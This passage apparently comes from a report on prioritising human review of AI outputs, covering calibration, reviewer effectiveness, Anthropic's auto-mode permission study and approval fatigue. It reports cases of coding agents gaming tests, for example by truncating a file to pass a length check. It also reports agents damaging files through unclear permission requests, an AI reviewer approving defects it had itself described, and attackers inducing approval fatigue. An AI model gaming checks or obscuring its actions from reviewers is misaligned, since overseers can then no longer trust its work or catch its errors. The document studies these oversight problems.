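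Marketing researchers have argued for years over a similar choice, whether to show an advertisement to the people most likely to buy the product or to the people whose decision the advertisement is most likely to change. The second group is the right target in theory, but it is much harder to identify. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, compared the two approaches using data on about 14 million users of an advertising platform. One model estimated how much the advertisement would change each person's chance of buying. A simpler model predicted who would buy without seeing the advertisement. The researchers trained this second model only on the 15% of users who had not been shown the advertisement. For any number of people targeted, the simpler model produced at least as many purchases as the first.

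Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, explain how this can happen. Suppose a company could estimate either the benefit of acting on each case or a related quantity that is easier to measure, such as expected loss. Let ρ be the correlation between the true values of the two quantities. Both estimates contain random noise. For the easier quantity, the true values vary λ times as much as the noise. For the benefit, they vary only 1/λ times as much. The correlation between each estimate and the true benefit is then

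- 1/√(1 + λ²) for the direct estimate of the benefit, and
- λρ/√(1 + λ²) for the estimate of the easier quantity.

The easier substitute is a better guide than the direct estimate whenever λρ is greater than 1. For example, if λ is 2 and ρ is 0.6, the correlation is about 0.54 for the substitute and 0.45 for the direct estimate.

In the hospital's queue, the correlation between expected loss and the value of review is only about 0.29. By this formula, expected loss would be the better guide only if λ were above 3.5. That is a demanding condition, but a hospital with years of error records and almost no data on its reviewers might meet it.

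Bad estimates of reviewers' performance can cancel the advantage of value-based selection. Suppose the hospital wrongly believes that reviewers correct half the errors in the forecast. It will review the forecast and the medication summary, and avert $725 instead of $1,000. If it makes the same mistake about the research synthesis, it will choose F and B, as expected-loss selection does. Small mistakes matter much less. If the hospital put the correction probability for the synthesis at 0.09 instead of 0.10, it would review the invoice total in its place and avert only $20 less.

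### When the rules agree

A simpler rule gives the same ranking as value-based selection when the factors it omits are the same for every output. With equal review times and no false corrections, this means:

- Stakes-only selection is right if p·s is constant.
- Uncertainty-only selection is right if s·L is constant and no output is more likely wrong than right.
- Expected-loss selection is right if s is constant.

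For example, if reviewers corrected 60% of the errors in each of the hospital's outputs, the best two to review would be F and B, the same two that expected-loss selection picks.

The rules also give the same order when the factors a rule omits rise with the ones it includes. If reviewers were most effective on the outputs with the largest expected losses, ignoring their effectiveness would not change the order. The omitted factors can also fall, provided they fall by a smaller factor than the included ones rise. Suppose one output has an expected loss of $1,000 and reviewers correct 60% of its errors, while another has an expected loss of $2,000 and reviewers correct 40%. The reviews are worth $600 and $800, so the second output still ranks first. If reviewers corrected only 25% of the second output's errors, its review would be worth $500 and the order would reverse.

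With a fixed budget, two rules can rank the outputs differently and still choose the same ones for review. Fernández-Loría and Loría distinguish between a score that puts every case in the right order and one that only identifies the right top group. The hospital needs only the right two outputs. Expected-loss selection would choose them if reviewers could correct more than 24% of the errors in the forecast and more than 15% of those in the research synthesis, because reviewing either one would then be worth more than the $600 from reviewing the medication summary.

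How these factors are related in practice depends on the work. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that the relationship between a person's risk and the benefit of helping them varied across five datasets. In the student-aid programme described in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), sending reminders to the students least likely to renew their aid would have been less effective than choosing students at random. AI outputs could follow the same pattern if the tasks hardest for a model are also the hardest for a person to check. The forecast and the synthesis both fit this pattern, accounting for 81% of the queue's expected loss but only a third of the loss that reviewing all six outputs would avert.

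## Estimating the probability of error and the stakes

Unlike the six outputs in the hospital's queue, real outputs don't come with exact figures, so someone has to estimate how likely each one is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do. Value-based selection multiplies these estimates, so the error probabilities have to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 10% of the outputs with an estimated 10% chance of error should turn out to be wrong.

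### Five sources of error probabilities

The easiest way to estimate the probability of error is to ask the AI system how confident it is in each output. This works fairly well for short factual answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 94% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 and 96% for DeepSeek Flash. The confidence values were less stable. When the researchers asked about the same answers again in different words, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of them.

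Stated confidence can be far too high on harder work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in one branch of geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems left after the researchers removed unsuitable ones, the model's average forecast of success was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Taken literally, the forecasts implied a 38% chance of failure, when the actual rate was 90%. They still had some use as a ranking, since a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Forecasting success before an attempt is probably harder than judging finished work.

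Models also assign higher confidence to answers that appear to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models assigned almost no confidence to some wrong answers when the user seemed to have written them, but up to 60% when the model seemed to have written them. Asking a model about an output as if someone else had written it may therefore give a better estimate of the probability of error.

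A second source is how often the model's answers match when the organisation repeats or rewords the same task. This works if correct answers match and wrong ones vary, but a model can also make the same mistake every time. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions and scored each answer's consistency across variants from 0 to 1. Their counts give an error rate of 5.8% for answers that scored at least 0.8, and 34% for the rest. The high-scoring group still contained 60% of all the wrong answers, because it contained 90% of the answers. For 78% of the wrong answers in that group, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake.

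The same level of agreement can correspond to a very different error rate on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a small check in which Claude Opus 4.7 answered each of 48 graduate-level science questions ten times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time. An organisation can't estimate the probability of error from agreement without checking some answers to questions of the same kind.

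A third source of error estimates is another model that acts as a judge. Suppose 20% of an agent's outputs are wrong, and the judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It then approves 78% of all outputs. An approved output has a 7.7% chance of being wrong (6 in 78), and a rejected one has a 64% chance (14 in 22). These figures depend on the judge's error rates, which can change when the agent does. Suppose a new version of the agent gets 30% of its outputs wrong, but its mistakes are subtle enough for the judge to approve half of them. An approved output now has a 19% chance of being wrong, but reviewers can't detect the change from the judge's verdicts alone because the approval rate is still 78%.

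Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found signs of this with coding agents. The more capable the agent, the more of its failed code changes the judges accepted. Li also corrected the verdicts on a new version of an agent using the judge's error rates on the old version, which raised the error in comparing the two versions' success rates from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

Adding more judges helps less than it might seem to, because judges often make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The paper estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information, using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the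 number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Here ρ was 0.56, so the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The problem remains when a judge is highly confident. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models checked the cases in which another judge had been most confidently wrong, and repeated its error in 32 of 36 verdicts.

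Even a coarse verdict can direct people to the right outputs, though. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had a language model label translations from English into formal logic as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and suggest corrections. With its help, people could bring one dataset to 90% accuracy by reviewing about 20% of the translations, instead of more than 76%. Better selection explains only part of the saving. Since 42.5% of the translations were initially wrong, fixing 20% of the dataset would have left accuracy below 78%, so the rest of the gain must have come from the model's own corrections.

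For software, automated tests are a fourth source. A failed test is strong evidence of an error, but a pass covers only what the test's author thought to check. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, examined 4,487 solutions by frontier models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, their system wrote new tests for requirements that the solution might break, and kept only tests that a known correct solution passed. They found that 34.4% of the solutions broke a requirement. In one case, the task called for smaller compressed data, and the agent cut off the end, which ruined the file but satisfied a test that checked only its length.

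The probability of error also depends on which tests the model ran. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), the model Qwen3.6-27B tested its own code changes before hidden tests determined whether they worked. When it had passed the test files most relevant to the task, 28% of its changes still failed the hidden tests, compared with 40% when it had run other tests from the same project. These are difficult benchmark tasks, and routine changes that pass their tests are probably wrong much less often.

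The last source is the record of similar outputs. If 12 of the last 400 invoice totals were wrong, 3% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next one, and every completed review adds to the record. This estimate is based on real outcomes rather than a model's self-reports, but it can be out of date as soon as the AI system changes. The record also has to be accurate, because when errors are rare, a few mistakes in it can change the estimate a great deal. Meyer and colleagues' automatic scoring first marked 14 of DeepSeek Flash's answers and 12 of Claude Sonnet 5's as wrong. When the researchers checked these by hand, they found that about a third were correct or disputed.

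### Calibration for the right outputs

The probability of error has to apply to the whole unit that a person reviews. Lonkar notes that high confidence in each piece of text on a bank statement does not make it likely that an amount is in the right column. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, each with a 2% chance of error. The report has a 33% chance of containing at least one error if the errors are independent, but only a 2% chance if they always occur together.

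Calibration also has to hold within each stakes class. Suppose an AI tool gives each of its 1,000 outputs a 5% chance of error, and 50 are wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. If 36 of the errors are among 900 low-stakes outputs and 14 are among 100 high-stakes ones, the true error rates are 4% and 14%. Anyone relying on the 5% estimate would underestimate the value of reviewing the high-stakes outputs by a factor of nearly three.

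A model's calibration often varies with the type of question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Nearly all the models were well calibrated on mathematics. The best models were somewhat underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a certain day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books.

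The researchers measured each model's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time.

An organisation can correct overconfident probabilities by comparing them with known outcomes, but the correction may not carry over to other work. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted a standard correction to a judge's scores on one kind of task and applied it to another. This made the scores less accurate in 34% of cases. Fitting the same correction on 16 checked answers from the new task reduced that share to 12%. Most of the judges were small models, so the exact rates may not apply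 to newer ones. Still, checking a few outputs from each stakes class takes little effort compared with the harm of getting a whole class wrong.

### Why rare errors matter most

In the hospital's queue, the contract clause has an estimated error probability of 0.001, and reviewing it is worth $90. If the true probability were 0.01, less than one percentage point higher, the review would be worth $900 and the clause would move from fifth place to first. In general, a change of one percentage point in p changes the value of review by 1% of s·L, which is $900 for the clause but only $2.50 for the open-ended forecast.

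Overall calibration scores change very little when a tool misjudges a small probability. Stating a probability of 0.001 when the truth is 0.01 adds only about 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, whereas stating 0.4 when the truth is 0.5 adds 0.01, over 120 times as much. A tool can therefore have an excellent score and still badly misjudge the probability of the errors that would do the most harm.

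Checking past outputs is a more direct test, but it takes a lot of them. If the true error probability is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to α and solving for p gives an upper limit after n outputs without an error:

upper limit for p = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 0.05, this is the 95% confidence limit. The table applies it to the contract clause.

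| Similar clauses checked, no errors found | Upper limit for p | Value of reviewing the clause at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | $5,234 |
| 299 | 1.0% | $897 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $90 |

The hospital would have to check about 299 clauses without finding an error to show that p is below 0.01, and about 2,995 to show that it is below 0.001. Few organisations have that many comparable contract clauses. When errors are rare and the stakes are very high, an estimate like the original 0.001 will often be a judgement that the available evidence can't confirm or refute.

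The formula for the value of review uses an average over the plausible values of p, not the upper limit. That average depends heavily on what the hospital believed before it checked any clauses. If it first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 50 error-free clauses would give an average of 1 in 52, or 1.9%, and reviewing the clause would be worth about $1,700. If it had good reason to start from one error in 1,000, and was as confident in that rate as if it had already seen about 1,000 clauses, the average would stay close to 0.1% and the value close to $90.

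### Measuring the stakes

The simplest way to measure stakes is in money, such as the amount of an overpayment plus the cost of the staff time spent recovering it. Lonkar recommends this only where evidence supports the amounts, and otherwise suggests recording how often errors occur in each severity class. Either way, the estimate should reflect how likely people are to act on the output, how soon someone would notice an error, and whether anyone could undo the harm.

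The stakes also depend on how many people use an output. A mistake in a leaflet might waste only $2 of each reader's time, but if 30,000 patients read it, the total loss is $60,000, which is more than the stakes of the medication summary in the queue. An AI-written template or piece of shared code can have high stakes for the same reason, even if each use matters little.

Severity classes work well for sorting outputs, but people often multiply the class numbers by likelihood ratings, and the resulting ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. Suppose the hospital rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5. An output with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5, so it ranks below an output with severity 2 and likelihood 3, which scores 6. But the numbers show only the order of the classes, so the hospital could just as well have labelled both scales 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The first output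 would then score 16 and the second 8. To make multiplication meaningful, the hospital has to give each severity class a typical loss, such as $100, $1,000 or $10,000, and each likelihood level a typical probability.

Someone also has to decide how to compare different kinds of harm, such as an error that would cost money and one that would endanger a patient. A model that rates the stakes may make that choice without stating it. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare answers that were each better on different criteria, without telling them how to weigh those criteria. In 29.8% of 400 such cases, GPT-6.1-sol did not state the trade-off that its verdict relied on. A hospital that uses a model to rate stakes should itself decide how to weigh such harms.

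When the loss is uncertain, L should be the average loss, because the value of review rises in proportion to the loss. The average can be far from the typical loss. Suppose an error usually costs $1,000 but has a 1% chance of costing $1 million. The average is $10,990, and the rare disaster accounts for 91% of it. A hospital that looked back at 50 such errors would have a 61% chance of finding no disaster among them, in which case it would set L at $1,000, about a tenth of the true average.

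For some loss distributions, even a large number of past incidents is a poor guide to the average loss. In a Pareto distribution, a common model for heavy-tailed losses, the chance that a loss exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/xᵃ. The average loss is three times the smallest loss if a is 1.5 and 11 times if a is 1.1, although the median rises only from 1.6 to 1.9 times the smallest. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Two organisations could therefore roughly agree on the typical loss from an error and still disagree by a factor of nearly four about L. For outputs whose losses have tails this heavy, requiring review in every case may be more sensible than arguing about the average.

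### Ranking outputs by noisy estimates

Ranking outputs by estimated value also tends to select those whose value has been overestimated. Suppose the hospital has 100 outputs, and reviewing any of them is worth $100. Its estimates of that value are right on average but have a standard deviation of $50. If staff review the ten outputs with the highest estimates, those estimates will average about $186. The hospital will expect to avert $1,860 in losses but will avert only $1,000. If each review cost $150 in staff time, all ten would probably look worthwhile, but the hospital would lose $50 on each.

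Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest ones will be too high on average, because overestimation is part of what puts an output at the top. The effect may also explain some of ChatGPT's overconfidence in the geometry experiment, since the model chose the problems using its own estimate of whether it could solve them.

The standard remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards the average for similar outputs. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves. If the true values have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and an estimate x has an error with standard deviation σ, then for bell-shaped distributions the best revised estimate is

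μ + (x − μ) · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage corrects the estimated values without changing their ranking. The correction still matters when comparing those values with the cost of review. If some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking can change too. Suppose reviews are worth $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $50. Reviewing one output has an estimated value of $400, with a standard error of $100. Reviewing another has an estimated value of $250, with a standard error of $25. Shrinkage reduces the first estimate to $160 and the second to $220, so reviewers should check the second output first.

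Errors in the separate factors also compound. If p, s and L are each typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of almost seven. A factor that the hospital can estimate only very roughly may therefore be better left out. Suppose that it knows its stakes exactly and that s is the same for every output. Let a be the standard deviation of log L across the outputs, b the standard deviation of the true log p, and e the standard deviation of the errors in its estimates of log p. If all three vary independently and follow bell curves, ranking by stakes alone works better than ranking by stakes times estimated p when

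e² > b²(1 + b²/a²).

For example, if stakes typically vary by a factor of 10 and error probabilities by a factor of 3, the hospital should ignore its estimates of p once they are typically wrong by a factor of more than about 3.4. Shrinking the estimates first would be better, because the right amount of shrinkage ensures that including p never makes the ranking worse on average. But the right amount depends on b and e, and a hospital with few error records may know neither.

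Wide classes are a simpler way to avoid relying on differences that may be noise. Suppose the hospital rounds every stake, error probability and correction probability in its queue to the nearest power of ten, judging nearness by ratio so that $5,000 counts as $10,000. The forecast, the invoice total and the medication summary then tie for first, with a value of $1,000 each. Reviewing two of the three at random would avert $737 on average. That is less than the $1,000 that the expected-value rule averts with exact figures, but more than any of the three simpler rules averts with them. If staff then estimated the values of only the three tied outputs more carefully, they would choose the invoice total and the medication summary and avert $980.

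## Whether a review would change the outcome

In the hospital's queue, reviewing the medication summary was worth more than reviewing the forecast because staff were far more likely to correct an error in the summary. An organisation has to estimate this correction probability (s), along with the error probability and the stakes. It can easily overestimate s, because a review averts a loss only if several steps all succeed in sequence.

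### The steps from an error to its correction

The reviewer has to notice the error, know the right answer or be able to find it, still have time to act, and have the authority to make their objection count. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, then

s = s(notice) · s(answer) · s(time) · s(heeded).

A reviewer with an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the four steps would avert the loss only 41% of the time. Because the probabilities multiply, improving a weak step usually helps most. Raising one step from 40% to 80% doubles the chance of averting the loss, while raising one from 80% to 100% increases it by only a quarter. If any step is certain to fail, the review has no value. For example, a pharmacist who finds a wrong dose an hour after a nurse has given it can't avert that loss.

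The second step matters less when reviewers can withhold an output. A pharmacist who can tell that a dose is wrong, but not what it should be, can still withhold the summary. The benefit of the review is then L minus the loss from doing without a summary.

Reviewers often lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the agent asked for permission in a way that didn't show what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything.

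In an experiment on AI-written code, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced where reviews broke down. They asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the supplied checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The researchers followed 71 of these hidden defects:

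| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The code contained a hidden defect | 71 | |
| The participant checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 56% |
| The check revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognised it | 30 | 86% |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, so s was 28 in 71, or 39%. Most failures occurred at the first step, when people chose what to check. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose that defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. If everyone had made a relevant check and the later steps had gone as before, participants would have fixed about 65% of the defects, compared with about 56% if only the later steps had been perfect. A list of things to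 test might therefore help such reviewers more than training in how to interpret the results.

The participants' confidence was not a reliable sign of success. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A single value of s for all code reviews would therefore be badly wrong for many of them.

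The chance that a reviewer catches an error also depends on the error's size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. If larger errors also do more harm, reviewers will catch the most harmful errors more often than a single average for s would suggest.

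A reviewer can also notice an error and still let it through. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 at its high effort setting approved 28 faulty code changes, even though it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour in question. A company could act on those 16 findings only if it read the review comments as well as recording the approvals.

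Human reviewers may lack the power to act on what they find. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that they need the authority to decide freely and enough time to use it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that they need motivation, which probably affects how hard they look.

A failed review can do more harm if the output won't be reviewed again. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for finding payment errors in SNAP, the US food aid programme. AI flags some cases for correction, and people review others as usual. By default, the simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Lowering the AI's rate to 60% left 25 jurisdictions able to meet their target, while lowering the reviewers' rate to 60% left 24. The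 reviewers' failures mattered slightly more because flagged cases got no second review, whereas an ordinary review could still find an error the AI had missed.

Better tools can raise s. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking court cases in which the defendant had not responded. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%, and cut the time per case by 26%.

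An organisation can measure s for its own reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they correct, provided that someone removes the ones they miss before release. The estimate will apply only to errors like the planted ones, and it will be rough unless many are planted. Even if all 71 cases in the coding experiment were independent, the 95% confidence interval for s would run from about 28% to 51%.

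### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts by default on several plans with an automated check called auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this check with human reviewers. Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the results support a decision it had already made.

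A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

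The 13.6% figure is probably too low for a careful developer working on an important project. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual, and many real errors are harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

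Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so differences in the users' work could explain some of the gap.

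The software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads.

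### Reviewer fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check blocked the same share throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who approve prompts quickly get through more of them, and they may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue may therefore explain only part of the drop.

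According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, identify "approval fatigue", in which people get used to prompts and start approving them without scrutiny, as a core weakness of human oversight. Google DeepMind expects some attackers to cause this fatigue on purpose. Many users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

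Attention can also fade when things go well. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive.

Reviewers may lose the skills they need over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who hand work to AI get less practice at it and become worse at spotting mistakes in it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding points where they have to stop and think. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, so it's unclear how quickly these skills decline in people who oversee AI agents.

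If fatigue lowers s, reviewing more outputs can mean catching fewer errors. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, and a person who reviews n outputs in a day corrects 0.8 × (1 − n/100) of the errors in them. They would correct 1.5 errors by reviewing 25 outputs, 2 by reviewing 50, and about 1.3 by reviewing 80. If they start with the outputs most likely to be wrong, the best number is below 50, because the later ones contain fewer errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly finds, in a model of people who approve coding agents' actions, that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some. The result comes from a simulation of fatigue, not from observing people.

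### Why a rejection rate does not measure the value of review

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but the rates don't show which kind of review is worth more.

Let R be the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects, and π the share of those rejections that are right. If release is the default and a rejection always stops the output, then p·s = R·π and (1 − p)·f = R·(1 − π). The formula for the value of review becomes

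value of review = R · (π·L − (1 − π)·K).

For the supplier payment, with L at $900 and K at $100, a reviewer who rejects 3% of payments could be worth very different amounts:

| Share of rejections that are right (π) | Value per review at a 3% rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | $27 |
| 50% | $12 |
| 10% | $0 |
| 3% | −$2.10 |

The last row describes a reviewer who rejects payments at random when 3% of them are wrong. At any rejection rate, the value is zero when π equals K/(K + L), which is 10% here. A reviewer who rejected 39% of payments and was right about only a tenth of those rejections would therefore add no value.

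The rejection rate also doesn't measure how many errors get through. A 3% rejection rate is perfect if 3% of permission prompts are dangerous and users reject exactly those, but terrible if 20% are dangerous. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rejection rate for prompts at 7%. The fall to 3% could mean that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands, that people pay less attention, or both.

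Reviewing a plan is probably often more valuable than reviewing a command, because a plan affects many later actions and is easy to change before work begins. The user also knows what they want better than the agent does. But some users will reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and testing whether plan reviews are more valuable would require finding out what would have happened if people had approved the plans they rejected.

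Users can also exercise control in ways that a rejection rate doesn't measure. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends looking at individual cases alongside correction rates, because a high rate doesn't always mean good oversight.

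### What a person adds after an automated check

If software already checks every output, the value of a human review depends on the errors that the software misses. Anthropic's published figures show how the testers and the automated check overlapped:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
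| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%). A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the commands were independent cases. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software.

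To work out what a person adds, let d be the share of wrong outputs that the check blocks and g the share of correct ones that it blocks. An output that passes the check is wrong with probability

p′ = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

Let s′ be the chance that a person averts the loss from an error that the check has missed, and let f be the person's false-correction rate on the correct outputs that pass. The person's added value per output is

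p′·s′·L − (1 − p′)·f·K.

Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous and each dangerous command would cost $10,000. Without an automated check, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands saves about $13.60 per command reviewed, before any losses from false alarms. Now suppose an automated check first blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones. (Anthropic reported the 0.4% rate for an earlier version of the check on its employees' real work.) Only about 0.11% of the commands that pass are dangerous. If reviewers catch 6 in 116 of those, they save about $0.58 per command reviewed.

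Most of that drop occurs because the check leaves about a ninth as many dangerous commands among those that pass. That alone would reduce the saving to about $1.52, even if people caught as large a share as before. The rest comes from the overlap in mistakes. If people also refused 3% of safe commands, their reviews would do more harm than good once each mistaken refusal cost more than about $19.

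How useful human review or an automated check appears depends on which one an organisation adopts first. In Anthropic's study, adding the automated check to human review would have reduced missed commands from 910 to 110, while adding human review to the automated check would have reduced them only from 116 to 110.

A second reviewer can add much more when the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the others together found 22 of the 29 it missed. In all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people who review papers after AI should probably start by checking for missing information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would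 also accumulate as more systems checked each paper.

### Ranking by the difference in error

Before AI systems could write reports or software, researchers studied the simpler problem of which cases an algorithm should decide and which should go to a person. In 2019, Raghu and colleagues proposed ranking cases by the difference between the algorithm's error probability and the person's. Under this ranking, even the algorithm's hardest cases should stay with the algorithm if people would do worse on them.

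When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, ranking outputs by how much review reduces the chance of error gives the same order as ranking them by the value of review. The algorithm's chance of error is p. After a review, the chance of error is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f, where the first term covers errors the person misses and the second covers errors they introduce. The reduction is p·s − (1 − p)·f, which equals the value of review when L and K are both 1.

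On the eye-disease images that Raghu and colleagues studied, individual doctors had an average error rate of about 5.5%, compared with about 4% for the algorithm. The doctors were still less likely than the algorithm to be wrong on about 5% of the images, and dividing the images between them in the best way reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. An organisation that compared only the averages would miss this improvement, because it would give every image to the algorithm.

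Better matching explains only part of that gain. Because the algorithm handled some of the images, the doctors had time for several of them to grade each remaining image and decide by majority. Estimating the difference was also hard, since ranking images by true error rates gave much better results than ranking them by predictions. The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the same method applies to newer systems.

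*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proved that this kind of ranking is optimal. For any model and any limit on the share of cases that people can take, the best policy sends people the cases where the model's expected loss exceeds theirs by more than some threshold. The threshold depends on the limit but is never below zero, so people should not take cases on which they would do worse, even if they have time to spare.

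The proof uses the expected loss of whichever expert handles the case, not the loss from the experts' average estimate. If the right answer is 50 and two experts estimate 40 and 60, their average is right, but each expert alone is off by 10. An organisation that measured a panel's accuracy and then assigned one reviewer to each output would overestimate s.

Okati and colleagues also showed that a model trained to handle every case is usually not the best one to use alongside people. It should specialise in the cases it will handle itself. Training a model together with the rule for passing cases to people is known as learning to defer. Much of this work treats the expert's performance as fixed, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers experts whose performance changes over time, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) considers experts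 who tire.

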